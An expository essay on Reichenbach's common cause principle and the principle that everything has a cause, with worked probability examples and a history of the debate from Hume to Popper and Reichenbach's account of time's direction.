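# Reichenbach's common cause principle and the principle that everything has a cause

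## Correlation, screening off and the two principles

Reichenbach's common cause principle is the thesis that if two things are correlated, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach first stated it precisely in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. The general causal principle, that everything has a cause, is far older.

Spohn, in *On Reichenbach's Principle of the Common Cause*, calls Reichenbach's principle a descendant of the older principle that everything has a cause, since both assert that causes exist, including causes that nobody has observed. Reichenbach's principle covers only correlated pairs, while the general principle covers every event. But when neither member of a pair causes the other, Reichenbach's principle says that they share a cause, which the general principle does not imply. Philosophers dispute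 whether either principle is true and what kind of claim each one is.

### The barometer and the storm

A mercury barometer often falls shortly before a storm but doesn't cause it. Both events follow a drop in atmospheric pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) credits this stock example to a 1969 work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose that pressure is low on 200 out of 1,000 days. The barometer falls on 90% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the others. Storms come on 50% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the others.

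| | Days | Barometer falls | Storms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 200 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| Other days | 800 | 40 | 80 | 4 |
| All days | 1,000 | 220 | 180 | 94 |

If we treat these frequencies as probabilities, the probability of a storm is 0.18 and that of a falling barometer is 0.22. The conditional probability of a storm given a falling barometer, written P(storm | fall), is the probability of both divided by the probability of a fall, which is 94/220, or about 0.43. An observer who sees the barometer fall should therefore more than double their estimate of the probability of a storm.

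Two events are independent when the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities. Learning whether one occurs then does not change the probability of the other. If falls and storms were independent, they would coincide with probability 0.22 × 0.18, or on about 40 days in the log, but they coincide on 94. Any departure from independence, upwards or downwards, is a correlation. Statisticians often reserve the word for linear relations between quantities, but Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, uses it in the wider sense, as do most philosophers who write on the subject. The definition also applies to variables, which are features that can take different values, such as temperature or the presence of a storm. Two variables are correlated if some value of one is correlated with some value of the other.

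The excess of 54 days disappears once the observer sorts the log by pressure. If falls of the barometer and storms were independent on the 200 low-pressure days, we would expect 0.9 × 0.5 × 200 = 90 coincidences, and there are 90. On the other 800 days we would expect 4, and there are 4. The barometer fails to fall on 20 of the low-pressure days, and storms come on 10 of those, the same proportion as on the low-pressure days when it falls. Once the pressure is known, the barometer provides no further information about the weather. In Reichenbach's term, pressure screens off the barometer from the storm.

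A short formula gives the size of the original excess. With L for low pressure, B for a falling barometer and S for a storm,

P(B and S) − P(B)P(S) = P(L) × P(not L) × [P(B | L) − P(B | not L)] × [P(S | L) − P(S | not L)].

The right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.0544, or 54.4 days in a thousand. If pressure were always low, P(not L) would be zero and so would the whole product. A common cause must therefore vary to produce a correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* makes this point against attempts to use the principle to infer the existence of atoms, since atoms are always present. The same entry distinguishes resemblance from correlation. Biologists infer a shared ancestor from the similar bones in human hands, bat wings and whale fins, but this similarity is not a correlation in the probabilistic sense.

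The common cause principle also concerns patterns rather than single occasions. On 4 of the 94 days when the barometer fell and a storm came, pressure was not low, and the two events were a coincidence.

### Causal graphs

Researchers draw structures like this one as causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect and no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The graph for the log has one arrow from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to storms. No arrow points to pressure, so it is an exogenous variable, meaning that its causes lie outside the model.

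An exogenous variable can still have causes outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the position of the knob is exogenous even though somebody turned it. The model also leaves out the oxygen that the flame needs. Such omissions are usually harmless. Papineau points out that researchers have to attend to common causes but not to all causes, because any quantity has an indefinite number of causes. Somebody who leaves pressure out of the weather log may well conclude that barometers influence storms, because pressure affects both. Leaving out a fault in the barometer creates no such danger, because the fault affects only the barometer.

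### The common cause principle in two parts

Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*, split the principle into a qualitative and a quantitative part. The qualitative part is the claim that every correlation has a causal explanation: one variable causes the other, perhaps through intermediaries, or they have a common cause, or both. Equivalently, if neither of two variables causes the other and they have no common cause, they are independent. Allen and colleagues find this form the most natural, since anyone who rejected it could not treat one team's experiment as an independent confirmation of another's.

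The quantitative part applies when a correlation is due to common causes alone. Let C be the complete common cause of X and Y, that is, all their common causes taken together. Then C screens off X from Y:

P(X and Y | C) = P(X | C) × P(Y | C)

for every combination of values. Reichenbach's own version had a single event in the place of C and attached four conditions to it; causal modellers have since extended the idea to whole graphs, as the causal Markov condition.

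The word "complete" matters because a partial common cause can leave some of the correlation unexplained. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the example of Harry and Johnny, two unconnected commuters who normally take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Both dislike full trains and like dining cars, so their choices are correlated. Sorting the days by whether the train was full does not remove the correlation, because the dining car still influences both men. The correlation disappears only when the days are sorted by both crowding and the presence of a dining car. A common cause that fails to screen off a correlation is therefore not a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle unless it is shown to be complete.

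In *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism*, San Pedro and Suárez (2008) distinguish in much the same way between the postulate that common causes exist and the criterion that they screen off correlations. They argue that the two are logically independent. An event might satisfy the criterion but have no causal significance, and common causes might exist without satisfying it. So even a proven failure of screening off would not refute the postulate that common causes exist.

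The way cases are selected can create a correlation between things that have no causal link, an exception so widely accepted that it is almost part of the principle itself. In Papineau's example, anxiety and body weight both raise blood pressure and are otherwise unconnected. Among people with the same high blood pressure, the calmer ones will tend to be heavier, because anxiety explains less of their high blood pressure. Blood pressure is a collider here, a variable at which two arrows meet. Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, calls selection bias the most familiar exception to the principle and adds that selection can also remove correlations. For instance, a log of only low-pressure days would show no connection between barometers and storms.

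### The general causal principle

The general causal principle has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, every variable in the world that a model represents has some cause. This allows for chance, since low pressure could be among the causes of a storm even if it produced one only half the time and nothing else determined when. In the strong form, a variable's causes determine its value. This is determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) describes roughly as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event.

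The general principle is also called the law of causality, the principle of causality or universal causation, and writers differ in how they divide it into versions. For example, Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature*, uses "Strong Causal Principle" for the claim that every event comes about according to a universal causal law.

The reference to the represented world matters because no finite causal graph without cycles can satisfy the principle that everything has a cause by itself. Following the arrows backwards always leads to an exogenous variable, which has no cause in the graph. The principle is a claim about causes outside the graph. If every exogenous variable has a cause in the world, each of those causes also has a cause, and causes never run in a circle, then the series of causes has no first member.

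### Neither principle implies the other

In a world that contains only atoms decaying at random, no decay has a cause, and none makes any other more or less likely. Nothing in this world is correlated with anything else, so the common cause principle holds trivially, while the general causal principle is false of every event. If each atom has two detectors beside it, and each detector catches a decay nine times out of ten whether or not the other does, the detectors' signals are correlated. The decay is a common cause that screens them off, as Reichenbach's principle requires. The decay itself still has no cause, and the principle does not require it to have one.

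Conversely, the general causal principle can hold while the common cause principle fails. Suppose there are a great many pairs of lamps that have always been flashing. Each lamp's state at one moment causes its state at the next, so that on always leads to off and off to on. The lamps don't influence each other, and nothing outside acts on them. The two lamps in each pair are in step, and at any moment half the pairs are lit and half are dark. Every state of every lamp has a cause that determines it, so the general causal principle holds even in its strong form. But the lamps in a pair are perfectly correlated. Both are lit with probability 1/2, whereas independence would give 1/4. The common cause principle fails because neither lamp affects the other and their causal histories share no event, however far back one traces them.

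This works only if the past has no beginning. If the lamps had a first moment, either a common cause would have set them in step, or their first states would be uncaused and the general principle would fail too.

The general causal principle does not rule out such lamps, because every lamp already has all the causes the principle requires. Somebody may object that the lamps are impossible because they could not stay in step for all eternity by sheer luck. That may be right, but the objection depends on the common cause principle itself or something equally strong.

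Allen and colleagues show, however, that the strong form of the general principle, added to the qualitative part of Reichenbach's, yields the quantitative part. In the weather example, suppose that determinism is true and that pressure is the complete common cause of the barometer's fall and the storm. Pressure and some further factors (faults in the instrument, say) then fix what the barometer does, while pressure and other further factors (perhaps the moisture in the air) fix whether a storm comes. The two groups of further factors cannot be causally connected, because pressure would then not be the complete common cause. They are therefore independent, by the qualitative part of Reichenbach's principle. Only these factors vary among days with the same pressure, so the barometer and the storm are also independent on those days. This argument is not available in a world with real chance,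 where screening off needs some other defence.

### What kind of claim?

Spohn observes that philosophers have taken nearly the same range of attitudes to both principles. Some regard a principle of this sort as a necessary truth. A necessary truth has no exceptions in any possible world, so if the lamps are possible, they would refute the common cause principle on this reading. Spohn thinks that the general causal principle is in a way knowable a priori, that is, without evidence from experience.

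Conceivable counterexamples would not matter if the principle were a contingent fact, one that is true of this world but might have been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a critic of an empirical generalisation has to produce an actual counterexample, not just a conceivable one. Papineau attributes a view of this kind to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop causal graphs and who has called the possibility of causal inference "a gift from the gods", perhaps not quite seriously.

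Papineau explains the link between correlation and causation by making the principle a consequence of what causation is. On this account, X causes Y when Y depends on X within an ordered system of deterministic laws whose exogenous terms are independent of one another. The link then follows mathematically. Spohn likewise holds that an adequate definition of causation makes the common cause principle true. But Papineau restricts the principle to quantities that such systems of laws govern, so a correlation without a causal link shows only that the quantities fall outside the principle's range.

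A principle might also be a rule of inquiry, an instruction to keep looking for causes. A rule is neither true nor false, so a correlation without a common cause would not refute it, although anyone who followed the rule in that case would waste time. Its value depends on how often the search succeeds. Different parts of a principle may also need different readings. San Pedro and Suárez, for example, take the existence of common causes to be a metaphysical claim and screening off to be a methodological one.

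## Does everything have a cause? The debate from Hume to Popper

In the early eighteenth century, most philosophers took it for granted that whatever begins to exist has a cause. In 1934, the philosopher of science Karl Popper excluded this claim from science and replaced it with a rule of method. Reichenbach had not yet formulated his common cause principle, but much of the later dispute over it repeats arguments from these two centuries.

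### Can reason prove it?

In *Why a cause is always necessary*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume (1739) asked how anyone could know that every beginning must have a cause. He argued that the maxim is neither self-evident nor deducible from self-evident truths, though he did not deny that events have causes.

Hume starts from the premise that we can separate any two distinct ideas in thought. The idea of a cause is distinct from the idea of beginning to exist, so we can conceive of an object that does not exist at one moment and exists at the next without thinking of anything that produced it. This conception contains no contradiction, so no reasoning from ideas alone can refute it. But a proof that whatever begins to exist must have a cause would have to show that an uncaused beginning is impossible, so there can be no such proof.

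Hume then rejected the proofs that other philosophers had offered. Samuel Clarke had argued that a thing without a cause would have to produce itself, and so exist before it existed. John Locke had argued that it would have nothing as its cause, and that nothing cannot be a cause. Both arguments assume that the thing must have a cause, which is what they were meant to prove. Thomas Hobbes had argued that a thing could never begin without a cause to single out one time and place. Hume replied that it is no harder to suppose that a thing begins at a certain time and place without a cause than to suppose that it exists without one. He also pointed out that although every effect has a cause by definition, it doesn't follow that everything has a cause, just as it doesn't follow from every husband having a wife that every man is married.

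Hume's step from what we can conceive to what is possible is open to challenge. Someone who pictures a stone appearing without picturing its cause has not thereby pictured a stone that has no cause. This objection weakens Hume's case that uncaused beginnings are possible, but it does not prove that they are impossible. Hume concluded that the belief that every beginning has a cause must come from experience.

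### A condition of experience

Immanuel Kant replied that the belief that everything has a cause could not come from experience, because nobody could experience events without it. He gave the argument in the *Second Analogy*, a section of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781).

Our perceptions always come one after another, whether or not the things we perceive do. Someone looking at a house may see the roof first and then the basement, although both are there the whole time. Someone watching a ship move downstream sees it first higher up and then lower down, and the ship's positions really do succeed each other. Because perceptions succeed each other in both cases, their succession alone doesn't distinguish the two. The observer can't distinguish them by observing time itself either, because nobody perceives it.

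For Kant the difference is that the observer could have looked over the house from bottom to top, but could not have seen the ship's positions in the reverse order. To regard an order as fixed is to think that the later state follows from something earlier according to a rule, and so has a cause. We can therefore experience something as an event only if we presuppose that it has a cause. Kant held that the objects we experience are appearances and must conform to the conditions of experience, so he concluded that every event among them has a cause. We still have to discover the cause of any particular event by observation.

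Hutton reports an objection that Arthur Lovejoy raised in 1906 and P. F. Strawson echoed in 1966. If the ship moved downstream and somebody watched it in the normal way, their perceptions had to come in a certain order, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream. Kant seems to have inferred that the event was necessary from the fact that the order of perceptions was.

The objection is most serious if Kant wanted to prove "same cause, same effect" and not just that every event has some cause. He seems to have wanted this, since he writes that an event follows "invariably and necessarily" on a condition in what precedes it. Béatrice Longuenesse has looked in Kant's remarks about the structure of time for a separate argument for the stronger claim. Hutton answers that a one-off causal link to the preceding state would fix an event's place in time just as well as a universal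 law would.

Hutton's solution is that Kant saw no gap between the two claims because his concept of a cause already includes a universal and necessary law. A critic could then accept only that every event has a "shmause", which is like a cause but need not follow any law. On Hutton's reading, Kant would reply that the mind has only a few concepts that do not come from experience, and that cause is the only one of these that could put perceptions in a fixed order. But Hutton concedes that Kant assumes causes are lawful by definition. For readers who do not share this assumption, the argument shows at most that every event has some cause.

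### A very broad induction

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), returned to Hume's view that the principle rests on experience, and tried to show that experience supports it well enough for science. He needed the principle because his methods for discovering causes depend on it. In his Method of Difference, an experimenter removes a factor A, keeps everything else the same and finds that B no longer occurs. This shows that nothing else present could have caused B, but to conclude that A did, the experimenter must assume that B had a cause.

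Mill also held that we know the principle by induction, by generalising from observed cases. He acknowledged the obvious objection that this was circular, since he also used the principle to justify induction. Some of his contemporaries avoided this circularity by calling the belief in universal causation an instinct. Mill replied that believing something does not prove it. He could also imagine events succeeding one another at random in some distant part of the universe.

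Mill's solution was to distinguish between two kinds of induction. People first learned that fire burns and that food nourishes by simple enumeration, which means generalising from observed cases because no exception is known. From many such regularities they generalised again, to the law that every event has a cause. This law let them use the stricter methods, which corrected many of the early generalisations. Simple enumeration is usually unreliable, since all the crows in one country may be black because of some local circumstance. But Mill thought that it becomes more reliable as the generalisation becomes wider. The law of causation applies to every event everywhere, so if it had exceptions, somebody should have come across one. Apparent exceptions also kept disappearing. Lightning, for example, seemed lawless until scientists identified it with electricity.

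This answers the charge of circularity, since the loose induction comes first and does not rely on the strict methods. It does not answer Hume's more general doubts about induction. Mill's claim that an exception would have come to light is weaker, because an uncaused event looks just like an event whose cause nobody has found. Mill put all such events down to our ignorance of their causes. That may have been reasonable given how often science had found the missing cause, but it meant that hardly any observation could have counted against the law. Still, he thought it would be folly to assert the law confidently of distant regions of the stars, where conditions might be entirely different.

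Mill also came close to the common cause principle. High tide at one point on the earth coincides with high tide at the opposite point. Neither causes the other, and both result from the attraction of the sun and moon. Mill argued that when two kinds of effect regularly occur together, either they share a cause or their separate causes occur together. But he made an exception for the ultimate properties of things. If blackness were an ultimate property of crows, no cause would explain why it goes with their other properties. He was writing about regularities without exceptions, so he did not need probabilities or screening off.

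### Equations without causes

In *On the Notion of Cause*, Bertrand Russell (1912) attacked Kant and Mill's shared assumption that science depends on a law of causality. He observed that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy. He thought the law of causality, like the monarchy, survived only because people wrongly believed it was harmless.

Russell first tried to state the law of causality precisely. His best version was that for every event A there is an event B and an interval of time such that, whenever A occurs, B follows after that interval. There has to be an interval because there is always another instant between any two instants. But something may happen in the interval to prevent B. If somebody puts a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake may upset the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, we must add to the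 cause that there is no earthquake, and then that nothing else interferes, until the cause includes the whole environment. A cause described that fully will almost certainly never occur again, so the principle "same cause, same effect" is either false or useless.

He argued that physics relies instead on differential equations. Given the positions and velocities of a group of gravitating bodies at one instant, the equations fix their positions at every other instant, earlier or later. The future determines the past in the same sense as the past determines the future, and nothing in the calculation is a cause or an effect. The equations hold at all times, even if no state ever recurs.

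Russell admitted that people can speak usefully of causes where the rest of the world makes little difference, as when a stone breaks a window. His argument does more damage to Mill, who based the law on repeated sequences, than to the idea that causes determine their effects. In June 1920 Albert Einstein similarly argued to the philosopher Moritz Schlick that we could regard the motion of comets as causal even if we knew gravitation only from comets that each passed once, no two on the same path. Schlick answered that something has to repeat, because the instruments that track a comet must work in the same way each time.

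Russell also pointed out a difficulty with determinism. However a particle moves, there are mathematical functions *x* = *f*₁(*t*), *y* = *f*₂(*t*) and *z* = *f*₃(*t*) that give its coordinates at each time *t*. If any function counts as a law, however complicated, then every possible world is deterministic, and calling ours deterministic gives no information about it.

### Chance in physics

Russell's equations still determined every state of a system from its state at one instant. In 1927 the physicist Werner Heisenberg derived relations that rule out such a calculation. The more narrowly an experimenter selects particles by position, the more widely their momenta vary, so nobody can prepare a particle whose position and momentum are both as exact as the old equations require. Quantum theory generally gives only probabilities for what happens next. A photon that meets a half-silvered mirror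 may have a probability of 1/2 of passing through and 1/2 of being reflected, and the standard theory does not determine which will happen.

Norton (2024), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, explains that over the nineteenth century, writers such as Pierre-Simon Laplace and Mill had reduced causation to determinism, so the failure of determinism looked like the end of causation. As late as 1958, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann announced in a lecture that "causality has definitely come to an end". Reichenbach (1931), in *The problem of causality in physics*, noted that some people saw the turn to statistical laws as giving up on science itself.

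But quantum theory threatens only the strong form of the general causal principle, according to which causes determine their effects. The lamp that emits a photon and the mirror in its path are still causes of its arrival at a detector, even if they do not determine whether it arrives. Kauark Leite (2012), who compares Russell, Schlick and Reichenbach with the neo-Kantian philosophers Grete Hermann and Ernst Cassirer, rejects the supposed opposition between probability and causality.

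Even the strong form was not clearly refuted. Popper pointed out that successful predictions about the frequency of heads do not show that single tosses of a penny are undetermined. Similarly, unknown factors might determine what each photon does, although a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964 restricted what such factors could be like.

### From a statement to a rule

By the early 1930s, Russell had shown how easily the principle becomes trivial, and the version with the most content seemed to conflict with physics. Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle of logical empiricists, concluded that the principle is a directive to look for laws that make prediction possible, rather than a statement. In a passage of *Die Kausalität in der gegenwärtigen Physik* (1931) that Popper quotes, Schlick reported that attempts to find a testable equivalent of the principle had produced only "pseudo-statements".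 He thought quantum mechanics had shown that the directive is useless beyond the limits set by Heisenberg's uncertainty relations, because there are no such laws to find there. *Why Moritz Schlick's View on Causality Is Rooted in a Specific Understanding* (2021) traces his position to a particular interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Popper credited Heinrich Gomperz with proposing, in 1907, that the principle be treated as a rule. His own argument, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), starts from causal explanation. We explain why a thread broke by deducing the break from a law about threads of that strength and the fact that somebody hung too heavy a weight on it. The principle of causality is then the claim that every event can be explained in this way. If "can" refers only to logical possibility, the claim is empty, because one can always invent a law from which the event follows.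 This is close to Russell's point about functions. If the claim is that strict laws really govern every event, it has content, but no observation could refute it, because a refutation would have to show that some event falls under no law, and failing to find a law never shows this.

Popper held that a scientific statement must be open to refutation, so he neither accepted nor rejected the principle that everything has a cause, but set it aside as metaphysical. He replaced it with the rule that we should never give up the search for universal laws and a coherent theoretical system, or the attempt to explain any event we can describe. Unlike Schlick, he denied that quantum mechanics justified suspending this search anywhere.

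Festini, in *Kant's anticipation of the treatment of the law of casuality*, finds the elements of Popper's rule already in Kant, and argues that treating causality as a rule weakens its necessity, since "every rule can be broken". But Kant thought no one could break his rule, because a mind that did not presuppose causes could not perceive an event. A physicist who stops looking for causes breaks Popper's rule but can still perceive a ship moving downstream.

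### What a rule can and cannot do

An epidemiologist who follows Popper's rule can look for the cause of an outbreak without first knowing that every event has a cause. This avoids Mill's circle, because the search does not rest on a premise that needs proof. Scientists could also keep the rule if they discovered that some events are truly random.

A rule to look for causes cannot serve as a premise. In Mill's Method of Difference, the experimenter rules out everything except A and infers that A caused B. This inference requires that B had some cause, which does not follow from a rule to look for one. Popper could accept this limitation because he treated "A causes B" as a conjecture to test, not as something to prove by elimination. But anyone who does argue by elimination must assume that at least the event in question had a cause.

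A rule also can't explain why following it works. In a world without regularities, investigators could follow the rule just as faithfully and find nothing. The success of science therefore depends on a fact about the world, but that fact need only be that a great many events have causes people can discover. This is a much weaker claim than universal causation, and evidence can count for or against it.

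Schlick's directive and Popper's rule also differ on when to stop searching. Schlick allowed that physics could show a search to be pointless, but Popper's rule makes no such exception. Popper himself tried to get past Heisenberg's limits with a thought experiment meant to show that quantum theory does not exclude more exact predictions. He withdrew it after Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg and Einstein found a mistake in it. One failed experiment does not discredit a search, but deciding how long to continue requires an estimate of the chances of success, which Popper's rule does not provide.

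For such reasons some philosophers wanted to keep the principle as a statement rather than a rule. *The Causal Principle* (1974) defends the view that "every event has a cause" can express a contingent claim, true or false of our world, and leaves open which it is. Heisenberg, Niels Bohr and Max Born had treated the principle as a statement, since they believed that physics had shown it to be false, and an instruction cannot be shown to be false. Popper granted that, on one reading, the principle is an assertion about reality. It can be true or false even though no observation could refute it, and a scientist may follow the rule while doubting the claim. Norton goes further than Popper and argues that no factual principle of causality has survived the history of science.

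Without a decisive test, the choice between determinism and indeterminism has to rest on indirect evidence. In a later note to his book, Popper accepted that one can argue for indeterminism by showing that it resolves difficulties and contradictions that other views do not.

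## Reichenbach's principle and the direction of time, 1938 to 1956 and after

Reichenbach inferred common causes from coincidences long before he stated a principle about them. In 1938 he did so to defend the view that physical things exist independently of our perceptions. In *The Direction of Time* he stated the idea mathematically and tried to use it to explain why time has a direction.

### Birds and shadows

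In *Impressions and the External World*, a chapter of *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach imagined all of humanity living inside an enormous cube with walls of white cloth. Birds fly outside. The sun casts their shadows on the ceiling, and a system of mirrors casts a second set on one of the side walls. The people can see the shadows but can't hear the birds, and repulsive forces keep them away from the walls.

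Eventually someone Reichenbach calls Copernicus points a telescope at the walls and notices that the shadows come in pairs. A short-necked shadow on the ceiling usually has a short-necked partner on the side wall. When one wags its tail, so does the other, and when one has its tail plucked out in a fight, its partner loses its own at the same moment. Copernicus concludes that each pair of shadows comes from a single animal outside the cube.

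Reichenbach was arguing against the positivists, who held that a statement about unobservable things means only what it implies about observable ones. For them, talk of birds was just another way of describing pairs of shadows. Reichenbach replied that two theories differ in meaning if the same evidence makes one more probable than the other. The shadows are very unlikely to match by chance, and if they did, there would be no reason to expect them to keep matching. The positivists could suppose instead that each shadow acts directly on its partner, which would predict exactly the same shadows as Copernicus's theory. Reichenbach still thought this less probable, because wherever people had observed matching changes in dark spots like these, a third body had cast them both.

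He then applied the argument to our own situation, with sense impressions in place of the shadows and physical things in place of the birds. The argument is weakest here, because the people in the cube have seen ordinary objects cast shadows, but nobody has ever compared an impression with a physical thing except through further impressions. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Reichenbach's cubical universe and the problem of the external world* (2011), finds two arguments in the chapter. One relies on the law of likelihood, which says that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. This law counts against coincidence, but it doesn't distinguish between birds and a direct influence between shadows, since both make the matching equally probable. To choose between those, Reichenbach needed the other argument, which also considers how probable the hypotheses were beforehand.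 Sober thinks that more recent ideas about causation and intervention can strengthen it. After Reichenbach, Wesley Salmon used common causes to defend realism about atoms.

Russell, who had dismissed the law of causality in 1912, was also reasoning this way by the time of *Human Knowledge* (1948). Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, raises the possibility that the principle originated in Russell's book. In Russell's example, several middle-aged women in different parts of the country married, insured their lives in favour of their husbands and then died mysteriously in the bath. The similarity between the cases led to the discovery of a common cause, a Mr Smith, "who was duly hanged". But Russell was writing about events that resemble one another in structure, and he did not say how improbable a coincidence must be before it needs a cause.

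### The conjunctive fork

*The Direction of Time* supplied a criterion. "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause," Reichenbach wrote. If both lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a burned-out fuse. If two neighbouring geysers spout at irregular intervals but always together, we suspect that they share an underground reservoir of hot water. A coincidence is improbable in Reichenbach's sense if the two events, A and B, are positively correlated. Their common cause C must then satisfy four conditions:

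1. p(AB | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)
2. p(AB | not-C) = p(A | not-C) × p(B | not-C)
3. p(A | C) > p(A | not-C)
4. p(B | C) > p(B | not-C)

Here AB means that both A and B occur. The first two conditions require that C and its absence each screen off A from B. The other two require that C make both A and B more probable. Reichenbach called three events that meet these conditions a conjunctive fork.

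He proved that the conditions imply the correlation. Write c for the probability of C, a₁ and a₀ for the probabilities of A with and without C, and b₁ and b₀ for those of B. Because of screening off,

p(AB) = c·a₁b₁ + (1 − c)·a₀b₀,

while the product of the separate probabilities is

p(A)p(B) = [c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀] × [c·b₁ + (1 − c)·b₀].

Multiplying this out and subtracting it from p(AB) leaves c(1 − c)(a₁b₁ − a₁b₀ − a₀b₁ + a₀b₀), which factorises to give

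p(AB) − p(A)p(B) = p(C)(1 − p(C)) × [p(A | C) − p(A | not-C)] × [p(B | C) − p(B | not-C)].

This formula gave the excess of 54 days in the weather log. The third and fourth conditions make both differences positive, so if C sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't, A and B are positively correlated. The same algebra shows that a common cause must be at least as strongly correlated with each of its effects as the effects are with each other, if we measure correlation by the excess over independence. The excess for A and C is c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀), and we get the excess for A and B by multiplying this by b₁ − b₀, which can't exceed 1. Hofer-Szabó reports that Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti, who derived this result in 1976, thought it too strong a requirement for a theory that allows real chance.

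In Reichenbach's best-known example, the leading man and the leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe fall ill together more often than one would expect. They usually eat at the same restaurants, where the food is occasionally tainted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. Each is therefore ill with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill with probability 0.17², or 0.0289. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.073, about two and a half times as high. The difference of 0.0441 agrees with the formula, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7.

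When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.064/0.073, or about 0.877. On about one in eight such nights, the food was fine and the two illnesses were a coincidence. As with the barometer and the storm, the principle supports an inference about types of event, but not about a particular night.

Sober and Barrett (1992), in *Conjunctive forks and temporally asymmetric inference*, point out that Reichenbach was unclear about whether the common cause is the shared meals or the tainted food. The shared meals explain why the actors' illnesses are correlated over a season. The tainted food explains why both were ill on a particular night, and the calculation above assumes that they eat together. Finding out that two people's illnesses have a common cause is a different problem from finding out what state that cause was in on a given night.

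Reichenbach also suggested that where there are several possible common causes, C could stand for at least one of them occurring. This doesn't work in general. For example, the two commuters to Washington both dislike full trains and trains without a dining car. Some trains have both faults, and each man is especially likely to avoid those, so their choices remain correlated even among trains with at least one fault.

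The four conditions are also not enough to make C a common cause. Suppose an inspector tests the troupe's food after every meal, and the test is positive exactly when the food was tainted. A positive result meets all four conditions, but it doesn't make anyone ill. It may not even come before the illnesses, since the conditions contain no reference to time.

### Which way do causes run?

Reichenbach left time out of the four conditions because he hoped to define its direction in terms of causes. The laws of classical mechanics can't determine that direction, because they hold equally well in reverse. A film of two balls rolling apart, played backwards, shows them rolling together, and both motions obey the laws. Glymour's *As Time Goes By* explains that Reichenbach therefore distinguished the order of time from its direction. An observer can work out from the laws and the balls' paths that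 one event lies between two others, but not which of the outer two came first.

If an effect is by definition later than its cause, we need a way to tell causes from effects without already knowing which came first. Screening off alone does not provide one. Suppose an infection causes a fever, which causes delirium. The fever may screen off the infection from the delirium, but it could also do so if the chain ran the other way, or if the fever caused both of the others.

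Reichenbach's solution was to look for events that screen off a correlated pair both before and after it. The fork is open to the future if only an earlier event screens off the two illnesses, open to the past if only a later event does, and closed if there is one of each. For example, the tainted food and the cancellation of that night's performance would form a closed fork with the two illnesses if both met the four conditions. Reichenbach thought there are many forks open to the future but none open to the past. A common effect might screen off its causes, but they would not be correlated unless they also had a common cause. Otherwise the future would explain the present, which he thought incompatible with the second law of thermodynamics. Glymour calls this the "No Fatalism" principle. It gave Reichenbach his definition of the direction of time, which is that in any conjunctive fork open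 on one side, C is earlier than A and B.

### What common effects do

Reichenbach claimed that common effects usually form conjunctive forks with their causes, but this is impossible when the causes are independent. If two events each changed the probability of a common effect E, and both E and its absence screened them off from each other, the formula above would give them a nonzero correlation, so they could not be independent. Glymour proves the same result in another way. Conditioning on a common effect typically makes independent causes dependent, as in the example of anxiety, body weight and blood pressure. Many statisticians were confused about this when Reichenbach was writing and long afterwards.

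He could have answered that the actors' illnesses are not independent, because tainted food makes them correlated. But Sober and Barrett show that a common effect rarely screens off even correlated causes. Let E be the cancellation of the performance. Among the cancelled nights, the illnesses are independent only if

[p(E | both ill) × p(E | neither ill)] / [p(E | only she is ill) × p(E | only he is ill)]

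equals

[p(only she is ill) × p(only he is ill)] / [p(both ill) × p(neither ill)].

The first ratio depends on how the theatre's manager responds to illness, and the second on how often people are ill. With the numbers above, the second ratio is 0.097² / (0.073 × 0.733), or about 0.176. The manager's decisions would have to give the first ratio exactly this value by luck. If tainted food then became twice as common, the second ratio would fall to about 0.121, and cancellations would stop screening off the illnesses unless the manager's policy happened to change to match. Tainted food would still screen them off however common it was.

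Sober and Barrett think that the two ratios rarely change together. For example, the probability that a smoker who works with asbestos gets lung cancer does not depend on how many smokers and asbestos workers there are. They replace Reichenbach's asymmetry with a more modest one. A common cause that screens off its effects generally continues to do so when the frequencies change, whereas a common effect screens off its causes only by mathematical accident. Even common causes often fail to screen off their effects, because they are remote or because the effects have other common causes.

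This weaker asymmetry still helps to explain why we know more about the past than about the future. Suppose that an ancient animal left both a fossil and a line of descendants. If the state of the animal screens off the fossil from the descendants, then on average we learn at least as much from the fossil about the animal as about its future descendants. In the troupe example, learning that the leading lady is ill raises the probability that the food was tainted from 0.10 to 0.47, but the probability that the leading man is ill only from 0.17 to 0.43. The theorem behind this applies to any event that screens off two others, whatever their order in time. It favours the past only because common causes screen off much more often than common effects do. It also concerns only how much we learn. We may still end up knowing more about the future event because we knew more about it to begin with,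 as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse.

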